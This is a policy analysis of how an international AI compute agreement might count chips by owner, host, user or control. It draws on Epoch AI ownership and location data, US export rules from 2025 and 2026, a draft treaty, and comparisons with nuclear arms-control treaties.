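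New chips are also easy to track at the source. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Chips already in use are harder to find, especially in small numbers. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can spot. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning from outside. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so a treaty would have to cover smaller and smaller sites.

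### Ownership

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The researchers estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon had supplied since 2022 and divided them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

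The dataset defines ownership loosely. If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's. It also credits a technology company with some chips that outside investors partly own through a joint venture. This definition is reasonable for tracking the industry, but a treaty would need a stricter test, or a rule that avoids the question of ownership, as START did for Britain's Trident missiles.

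Governments own few of the chips, even where they promote the purchases. Projects to build national AI capacity, backed by governments outside the United States, accounted for around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the resulting data centres. The "China" category likewise refers to companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state.

### Location

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of where chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production data. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The method works because factories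 in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most leave a customs record there.

China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, according to 何, but a much smaller share of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips would therefore give China a larger share than one that counted computing power, much as START I and New START gave different warhead totals for the same missiles.

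Customs records can also conflict. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling. Anyone relying on Malaysia's records alone would conclude that most of those servers were still in Malaysia.

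### Use

The third dataset covers the compute that five American developers use for research, training and running their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
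| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The researchers relied mainly on how much electrical power developers said they had, along with financial filings, analysts' estimates and their own study of large data centres. OpenAI, for example, reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips among AI research, advertising, cloud customers and other work.

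OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which owns many chips, has also begun renting some to Anthropic and Google.

The dataset does not yet cover Chinese developers, and it does not give the chips' locations. It also treats the developer as the user. OpenAI serves around one billion people worldwide, so a treaty that counted by user would need a rule for whether a question typed in India counts toward India's total or the United States' total.

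### Why the figures cannot be combined

Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's compute, and the United States hosts 72 percent. These figures do not show that American companies keep nearly all their chips at home, because the 71 percent leaves out every other American owner, including SpaceX and CoreWeave, and some of the chips in the United States may belong to foreign companies. If American companies owned 80 percent in total, at least 8 percent of the world's compute would be American-owned and abroad. Epoch AI says the largest American cloud companies fairly commonly build data centres in other countries, but its ownership data do not record where the chips are.

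The datasets also count a chip at different times. The ownership figures mostly count it when the maker delivers it, and Epoch AI notes that the delivery may be to a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months longer. Customs officers record a chip when it crosses a border, and the estimates of use depend largely on data centres that already have power. The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, while the location figures continue into 2026.

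Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. The ownership dataset excludes these chips from China's total unless a reader switches on a separate category for them. Until then, it presumably counts them under another owner, since the makers sold them to somebody.

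The smuggling estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, as Epoch AI explains. An American-owned chip in Malaysia that runs work for a Chinese company appears in neither the Chinese ownership figure nor the smuggling figure.

### Known owners, unknown addresses

Koopmanschap and Barten compared Epoch AI's ownership data with its catalogue of large data centres. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. But the data centres they had identified housed only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no identified location.

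This is partly because the researchers looked for the largest data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images. A government that could demand records from the owners would find many more. Still, outsiders checking declarations would have better evidence for who owns chips than for where they are, and inspectors need to know the locations. For strategic missiles it was the other way round, because satellites could photograph the silos, and ownership was seldom in doubt until the Soviet Union broke up.

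Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that limited how companies could distribute their chips among countries. It put the United States and 18 allies in a top tier. A company headquartered there could apply for a general approval to build data centres in most other countries without a licence for each shipment. An approved company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least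 half in the United States.

Suppose an approved American company owned 1 million H100-equivalents. It would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the top tier, including at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the top tier, including up to 70,000 each in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India.

These limits counted chips toward their owner and restricted where the owner could keep them, somewhat like the zones in the CFE Treaty. They did not cap the total in a host country, so five companies of this size could together have put 350,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE. Because the limits were percentages, a company could have expanded abroad as long as it also expanded at home.

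For buyers without such an approval, the rule set a ceiling on imports by host country. Most countries outside the top tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. Small orders and shipments to companies with the general approval did not count toward this ceiling, and trusted local companies could apply for a larger quota of their own. A chip in Abu Dhabi could have counted toward Microsoft's 7 percent or the Emirati ceiling, depending on who bought it.

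The limits never took effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The export rule of November 2026

The regulation that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a test based on the user. Until then, American controls applied mainly to the shipment of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could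 therefore usually rent one abroad.

Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

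The test can also apply after delivery, if a data centre takes on new Chinese customers. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule thus has the same purpose as the non-circumvention clause in SALT II, but it specifies the forbidden act and a number.

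The rule also has a host test, which requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling. Qualifying buyers or users headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transaction.

A data centre in Malaysia shows how the tests combine. If a Malaysian company buys the chips, the exporter needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. If an American company buys them, the exporter may only need to report the sale. But if either company plans to rent more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese customer, the user test applies. The United States can use all three tests at once because it is deciding whether to allow a transaction and does not have to add the chips to any country's total.

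### The US–UAE data centre agreement

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services to the region. The first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 agreed to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

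Reuters reported on a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would receive a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The UAE's annual total would therefore be 500,000 if chips were counted by host, but only 100,000 if they were counted by owner. For every data centre G42 built in the UAE, it would also have to build a similar one in the United States, so each country would host chips owned by the other's companies.

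The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The 500,000 figure is therefore better evidence of what the two governments were considering than of how many chips are in Abu Dhabi. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for certain country groups, including the UAE's, so Washington can still slow or stop deliveries.

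The arrangement resembles nuclear stationing in that American staff are to run American equipment on a partner's territory. But the UAE also gets its own chips, whereas no NATO host gets its own American bombs. The United States can withhold new chips and impose conditions on the operators, while the Emirati government has authority over the site and its electricity supply.

### Who answers for a chip in a draft treaty

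The proposal by Scher and colleagues includes the text of a treaty whose articles assign duties to states. It does not use the terms owner, host and user consistently, and readers have to combine several articles to work out who is responsible for a foreign-owned chip.

Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". It allows only parties to "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The parties are states, but companies own most of the chips. The sensible reading is that a company may own such chips if its home state has joined, but the article does not say how to determine a company's home state. One solution would be to use the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, as the November 2026 export rule does.

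Under **Article II**, the treaty covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have a fast enough connection or work together over a network. A cluster could therefore cross a border. If a company linked 10 H100s in Finland with 10 in Sweden, the cluster would exceed the limit although neither country's share would. The article defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction."

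The draft also defines an H100-equivalent differently from Epoch AI. It starts from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI compares speeds with 8-bit numbers where it can. The two measures could differ by a factor of two for a chip that does not support 8-bit calculations, so negotiators could not simply copy the public estimates into a treaty.

**Article IV**, which covers use, prohibits each party from conducting training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations or allowing "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each party must report runs above 10²² operations in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve them. If a South Korean company trained a model on an American company's chips in Malaysia, all three countries could claim jurisdiction over some part of the run, but each might leave the report to the others.

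Article V comes closest to a counting rule. Each party must ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities open to inspection. Lawyers usually understand a state's jurisdiction to include its territory, but jurisdiction can also extend to the state's nationals and companies abroad. The rest of the article makes more sense if the host country is responsible for the clusters. For example, inspectors may need to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, and only the host can guarantee that.

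Each party must also submit a register of "their" clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. The article does not require the register to name the owner or the customers. A party must give 14 days' notice before it transfers chips, and for international transfers both the sending and the receiving state must coordinate with the treaty's technical body. The wording about routing and receipt suggests that a transfer means physical movement, so selling chips without moving them might not require notice, and taking on a new customer almost certainly would not.

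Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. START I treated empty missile silos in much the same way.

On balance, Article V makes the host responsible. If the host has not joined, Article V would cover an American company's cluster there only if American jurisdiction extended to the company's property abroad. If instead Malaysia had joined and a company from a non-party owned chips there, Malaysia would have to declare them under Article V, and the company would apparently have to give them up under Article I.

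### National totals in other proposals

None of the articles discussed above gives a state a maximum number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including this one, into categories, and none of their categories is a national total either. Four of the eight set limits on training:

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring above | Cap on chip production | Registry of chip locations |
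|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Yes | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | No | Yes |

Miotti and Aguirre also propose maximum processing speeds, equal to about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre, based on the 16-bit speed in Scher's draft. These limit how much computing power can work together, but not how many such systems a country can have. A production cap limits the number of new chips without dividing them among countries.

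The other four proposals, by Wasil, Harack, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart, focus on verification and don't specify the thresholds. All four include a registry of chip locations. Of the rules and proposals described here, only the AI Diffusion Rule gave countries numerical ceilings. The United States set those ceilings unilaterally and exempted the approved companies that were likely to own most of the chips.

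## Counting foreign-owned chips in a compute agreement

A compute agreement could set national ceilings on AI chips or only monitor the chips. If it sets ceilings, the counting rule determines each country's total and therefore whether it is in breach. If it only monitors, the rule determines which government declares a chip and which one admits the inspectors.

Some overlap in declarations is acceptable for monitoring. If a company from one country keeps chips in another and both governments have to declare them, inspectors can compare the two lists. Gaps, where neither government has to declare the chips, do more harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the chip uses that states declare and checking that there are no undeclared uses. If inspectors find an undeclared data centre, they need to know which government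 should have declared it. Ceilings need a stricter rule than monitoring, because a chip that counts toward two countries' totals uses up part of both allowances.

### The same chips under three rules

This example uses three hypothetical countries, A, B and C, and a treaty that measures chips in units of equal computing capacity. A's companies own 800 units at home and 200 in B. C's companies own 100 at home and 50 in B. B's companies own 30, all at home. C's companies also rent 60 of the 200 units that A's companies own in B. The owners use all other units themselves.

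| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | |
| Counted by owner | 1,000 | 30 | 150 | No breach |
| Counted by host | 800 | 280 | 100 | B is 180 over |
| Counted by user | 940 | 30 | 210 | C is 10 over |

A can also add 200 units at home if units are counted by host, but none if they are counted by owner. Under the user rule, a single rental contract puts C over its ceiling.

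The ceilings would depend on the counting rule. B would hardly accept a ceiling of 100 if the 250 foreign units on its territory counted toward it. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the rule before the numbers, or on both together.

No treaty has applied any of these rules to chips, so any judgement about who would gain or how a state could cheat is an inference from the weapons treaties and from invented numbers like these. The weapons treaties suggest five possible rules:

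| Rule | Closest precedent | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count by owner | START I and New START | No breach |
| Count by host | Nuclear-weapon-free zones | B is 180 over |
| Count by control | The NPT's ban on transferring control | Depends on the definition |
| Separate ceilings for owner and host | The adapted CFE Treaty | No breach if B's territorial ceiling is at least 280 |
| Ban on foreign basing | START I and New START | 250 units must leave B |

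### Counting by owner

The START treaties counted missiles toward the state that had them in its launchers. The equivalent rule for chips would count them toward the home state of the company that owns them. B gains most from this rule, because it can host 250 foreign units and earn money from them while using only 30 of its ceiling of 100. A does worse than under host counting, because its units in B use up the rest of its ceiling.

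A company can get around a rule that counts chips by owner by changing the owner on paper. Suppose A's company sells its 200 units in B to a leasing firm from a country outside the treaty and rents them back. A's total falls to 800, and its companies can buy 200 more, even though A's company still uses the original 200. A non-transfer clause like the one in New START would forbid the sale, but also a lot of ordinary trade. A narrower clause could keep the units in A's total for as long as A's companies use them.

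Inspectors can't tell who owns a chip by looking at it. They would need contracts, company accounts and a register of serial numbers, and even these might name only a shell company. A treaty could define ownership by where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as the US export rule of November 2026 does, but this would work only if every party kept company registers that named the real owners and let the other parties see them.

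### Counting by host

A nuclear-weapon-free zone sets a limit of zero on nuclear weapons in a territory, whoever owns them. A compute agreement could limit the chips in a territory in the same way, but with a limit above zero. The host state also has the most familiar legal claim over those chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory, and that governments commonly rely on this principle for data centres.

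Host counting favours countries whose companies own many chips abroad. The three ceilings in the example add up to 1,300 units, and companies from B and C own 180. A's companies could therefore own up to 1,120 units by using the room left under B's and C's ceilings, compared with 1,000 under owner counting. B might be glad to sell its unused allowance, but A, the largest owner, would then have avoided its limit.

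Companies could also move chips to a country that has not joined the treaty. If B had not joined, counting by location would leave out all 280 units there, although 250 of them belong to companies from A and C. Counting by owner would leave out only the 30 that belong to B.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways for inspectors to check directly where chips are. They could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could send messages to a chip and time its replies to work out roughly where it is. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

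Anyone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies could defeat this second method by answering from somewhere else. The method may also be too coarse for a treaty that counts chips by host country. Even a reply within one millisecond only places the chip within a radius of 150 kilometres, which is too wide to distinguish Singapore from southern Malaysia. The method could still show that a chip had not gone to another continent.

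### What control of a chip would mean

The NPT did not define control of a nuclear weapon, and a compute agreement could have the same problem with chips. Control of a chip could mean at least three things.

The host government, B, can cut off a data centre's electricity. Backup generators would delay the effect, but the police could also enter the building. These measures give B only a veto, because it can stop A's chips but cannot make them run B's software.

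*Administrator access* is the highest level of permission on a computer. Whoever has it can install software and decide who else may log in. The data centre's operator may keep it or give it to a customer who rents whole machines.

A chip with remote shutdown would work until someone disabled it from a distance. The electronic locks on American bombs in Europe are similar, but they keep a bomb unusable until someone enters a code. A chip that stopped working unless its owner renewed a licence every month would be more like these locked bombs.

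The next table applies these definitions to the example. It assumes that C's companies have administrator access to the 60 units they rent, and that every owner can shut down its own chips remotely.

| Meaning of control | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 800 | 280 | 100 | 1,180 |
| Administrator access | 940 | 30 | 210 | 1,180 |
| Remote shutdown | 1,000 | 30 | 150 | 1,180 |
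| Any of the three | 1,000 | 280 | 210 | 1,490 |
| Power to run the chip without another state's consent | 800 | 30 | 100 | 930 |

Each of the three precise definitions gives the same totals as one of the simpler rules (host, user or owner). The two broader definitions give the wrong sum. One counts any power to start or stop a chip as control, which overcounts by 310 units. The other follows what Western governments took control to mean in the 1960s, the ability to act without another state's agreement, and leaves the 250 foreign units in B out of every party's total. Drafters would do better to name the specific fact they mean than to write "control".

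The result for remote shutdown also depends on who holds the switch. If a manufacturer in A could disable every chip it had ever sold, A's total would be 1,180 and the other two would have none. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that could also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A switch that needed shared approval would resemble the dual-key missiles of the 1950s, and no single state would control the chips.

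A treaty might instead assign control by the nationality of the company that operates the data centre. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment. Chinese companies operated projects with 5 percent of the investment, probably an underestimate because information on China is scarce. The researchers could not identify the operator for projects with 36 percent of the investment. Their data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Still, a treaty that counted by operator would have added a large part of the data centre capacity outside the United States to the American total and left another large part unassigned until governments demanded better records.

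A state could evade a control rule by splitting control of the chips among companies. A's operator could give administrator access to a firm in B, which could pass it on to a customer in C, and each government could say that control lay elsewhere. Inspectors would have to examine contracts and computer permissions, which can change in minutes.

Checking who uses the chips is harder still. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of its chips' work and a verifier reruns some of it to check the record. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. C's 60 rented units provide 43,200 unit-hours in a 30-day month. If the record explains 40,000 of them, the other 3,200 equal about four units working all month. For a national total, inspectors would also need to know who each customer was, though not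 what the customer was computing, whereas a limit on training large models would require them to know the computation but not the customer.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not reliably verify rules on data centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort developing the methods. An agreement that started sooner would have to rely on where chips are and who owns them.

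### Separate ceilings for owner and host

Suppose the compute agreement follows the adapted CFE Treaty. The agreement keeps the national ceilings of 1,000 for A, 100 for B and 200 for C, and adds territorial ceilings of 1,000 for A, 300 for B and 200 for C. A's 200 units in B count toward both A's national ceiling and B's territorial ceiling, and no country is in breach.

This removes A's main advantage from host counting, because its companies cannot own more than 1,000 units wherever they put them. It also stops B from hosting an unlimited number of foreign chips. But B may have to choose between its own companies and its foreign tenants. Its companies own 30 units and are allowed 100. If they bought the other 70 and kept them at home, B would host 350 units, 50 over its limit. B would then have to make A or C remove some of theirs, and long contracts could prevent this for years.

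Each government would declare both the chips its companies own and the chips on its territory. If country A declares 200 chips in country B, but B lists only 150 as belonging to A, inspectors can start by investigating the discrepancy. The drawback is that the parties have to verify both ownership and location.

Renting is the obvious way round both ceilings, since C's 60 rented units count toward neither of its totals. The parties could add a third ceiling on use, or require a licence for rentals above a certain size, as the new American export rule does for Chinese customers. A licence would be easier to manage because no one would have to calculate a national total of computing work.

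### A ban on foreign basing

If a compute agreement banned foreign basing, as the START treaties did, A would take 200 units home and C would take 50. A would then have 1,000 units, B 30 and C 150, whether the agreement counted by owner or by host, so the drafters would not have to choose between the two rules.

Inspections would also be simpler, because each government would admit inspectors to its own companies' sites on its own territory. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring is easier when chips are in fewer countries, since fewer governments have to take part.

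B would lose the most, because 89 percent of the units on its territory would leave. Many governments have encouraged data centres at home in the name of *digital sovereignty*, the idea that a state should control its own digital systems. Richardson and colleagues warn that a local data centre does not guarantee this control if a foreign company runs it, but a host would probably still prefer a foreign-run data centre to none.

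A's companies could sell 70 units to companies in B, which would fill B's ceiling exactly. But if A's companies lent the money for the purchase and then rented the chips back, they would still effectively control the chips, even though B's companies owned them. A ban on basing chips abroad would need a clear rule on such arrangements to avoid disputes like the one over American submarines at Holy Loch.

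Distance also matters less for chips than for weapons. The bans in the START treaties kept bombers and submarines from being based near the other side's borders. But a chip can serve a customer on another continent, so C could rent 60 units in A instead of in B, and the ban would not affect C's use.

A partial ban might be easier for hosts to accept. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, for instance, 128 chips. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join others in training a large model, which requires moving much more data. The agreement could let companies keep only these restricted groups abroad. New START similarly stopped counting bombers that the United States had converted to carry only conventional weapons. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had removed the data limit.

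### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A government owns its missiles and can promise to keep them at home, but most AI chips belong to companies, which can merge, sell their property or move their headquarters. If the company that owns A's 200 units in B moved its headquarters to C, C's total would rise from 150 to 350, far above its ceiling, without any decision by C's government. The parties would need laws that let them block or delay such moves. The nearest precedent is the end of the Soviet Union, which left missiles in new countries without anyone moving them, but that happened only once, while companies reorganise often.

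Companies can also divide a chip's work in a way that has no military equivalent. If C rents 120 of A's units for half the year instead of 60 for the whole year, its average use, including its own 150 units, is still 210, but its peak use is 270. A ceiling on average use would let C run one very large project and then stop, while a ceiling on peak use would treat a week of heavy use like a permanent increase.

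The work can also spread across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, agreements would have to cover small data centres too. Tan (2026) adds in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that customers can split a training run among several clusters to hide its size, and can conceal their identity and location behind shell companies and private network connections.

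Leasing makes it harder to say who a chip belongs to. Tan reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 advanced chips through a data centre in Indonesia. A cloud provider may itself lease its chips from a finance company, and its customer may resell some of its time on them. A bank in one country, a cloud provider in a second and a developer in a third could all have rights over the same chip. START handled the pooled Trident missiles by counting what was in American launch tubes, whoever owned the missiles. The comparable physical fact for a chip is its location, which is an argument for counting chips by host country, or at least for recording where they are.

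The host also has more power over foreign chips than Belgium or Germany has over American bombs. American soldiers guard the bombs, but private guards and the host's police protect a data centre, and the host's courts can order its seizure. If B seized A's 200 units, A's companies might still legally own them while B used them. An owner-based rule would then count the units toward A, so the agreement would need a procedure for seized chips. Remote shutdown would reduce B's gain from a seizure, but many hosts would object to foreign control of the shutdown mechanism.

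Yet the owner's home government keeps its influence when chips go abroad, because international law also lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to hand over data held abroad. They argue that a legal claim gives a government actual control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates, and that existing international agreements also matter. A company from country A with a data centre in country B could receive contradictory orders from the two governments, a problem that an American unit at a Belgian base would be much less likely to face.

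### Exceptions for existing contracts

Companies would ask for an exception for their existing contracts, like the one in the START treaties for American missile supplies to Britain. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, much longer than the 90-day grace period in the new US export rule.

An exception with no numerical limit could make a ceiling ineffective. Suppose the agreement counts chips by user, sets C's ceiling at 200 units, and exempts C's contract for 60. C's counted total falls from 210 to 150, so it can add 50 units and use 260. The British exception in START had no numerical limit either, but Moscow could see Britain's four submarines. Britain also could not add submarines as quickly as a cloud customer can sign a larger contract, which can take an afternoon.

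The parties could instead register each exempt contract, with its number of units and end date, and count any renewal in full. The cut-off date for exempt contracts would also need to fall before the talks became serious. If the exemption covered every contract signed before the agreement, companies would have a reason to sign as many as possible during the negotiations. The INF Treaty's definition of a basing country had a similar cut-off date, five weeks before the signing.

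Hosts would probably support a generous exception. Tan expects them to object to American controls on rentals, which would cost them income and extend American authority over buildings on their soil. A multilateral agreement would be less one-sided, but a host that had not joined would have the same complaint.

### Inspecting chips in a country outside the agreement

Suppose A and C have joined the agreement but B has not. Under an owner-based rule, A's 200 units in B still count toward A. C will want to check them, but its inspectors cannot enter B without B's permission.

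The Basing Country Agreement of 1987, under which Western European hosts admitted Soviet inspectors, is a model. A could make a similar agreement with B for the units that belong to A's companies, and C would need one for its 50. Neither agreement would give inspectors a right to see the 30 units that belong to B's companies. B could also refuse, or demand something in return. The hosts in 1987 were American allies that wanted the INF Treaty to succeed, while B might be a neutral country that mainly wanted the business.

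Because so few countries can make advanced chips, those that do have some leverage. They could refuse to export any to a host that did not admit inspectors. This would work better for future deliveries than for chips already in place, and less well if B could buy Chinese chips instead.

Some checks would not need B's permission to enter the site. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

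- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

A could fit the chips and recording devices before export, give C access to the results, and make its companies' engineers available for interviews in A. B could still interfere, for example by forbidding the devices or blocking their signals. Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, so at first C would depend mainly on people and intelligence.

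The counting rule could make up for weak evidence. If units in a country without inspections counted as one and a half each, A's 200 units in B would count as 300, and its total would be 1,100. To meet the limit, A would have to bring all 200 home or scrap 67 of them. START I similarly assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads in place of what the other side could not see. A flat ban on keeping chips in countries outside the agreement would be simpler, but it would punish companies for a decision by the host government.

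### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are not discussing limits on chips, and the AI projects they are discussing do not require anyone to count chips. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes plans for the dialogue, in Shenzhen, to cover methods of testing AI and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

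Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

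*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through third countries took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build up its own supply. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

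Researchers have made more progress than diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals for AI into claims that each could check. It describes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but concludes that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

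If the two governments negotiated ceilings, they would probably prefer different counting rules. Counting by owner or by host would leave the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia out of China's total, which would suit China. The United States would want those chips to count toward China. The dispute would matter less if the new export rule stopped most of the renting, but China would then have less reason to accept a ceiling on its own chips unless it got access to American ones in return.

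Agreeing on the size of the ceilings would be harder than agreeing on the counting rule. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Ceilings of 1,000 for A and 200 for C would leave C in that position under any of the five rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974, but their forces were already similar in size. Equal ceilings of 1,000 would let C's companies grow more than sixfold from 150 units, while A's could not grow at all. At 500 each, A's companies would have to give up half their chips. A compromise could start with unequal ceilings and equalize them over several years, but A would then have to agree in writing to lose its lead.
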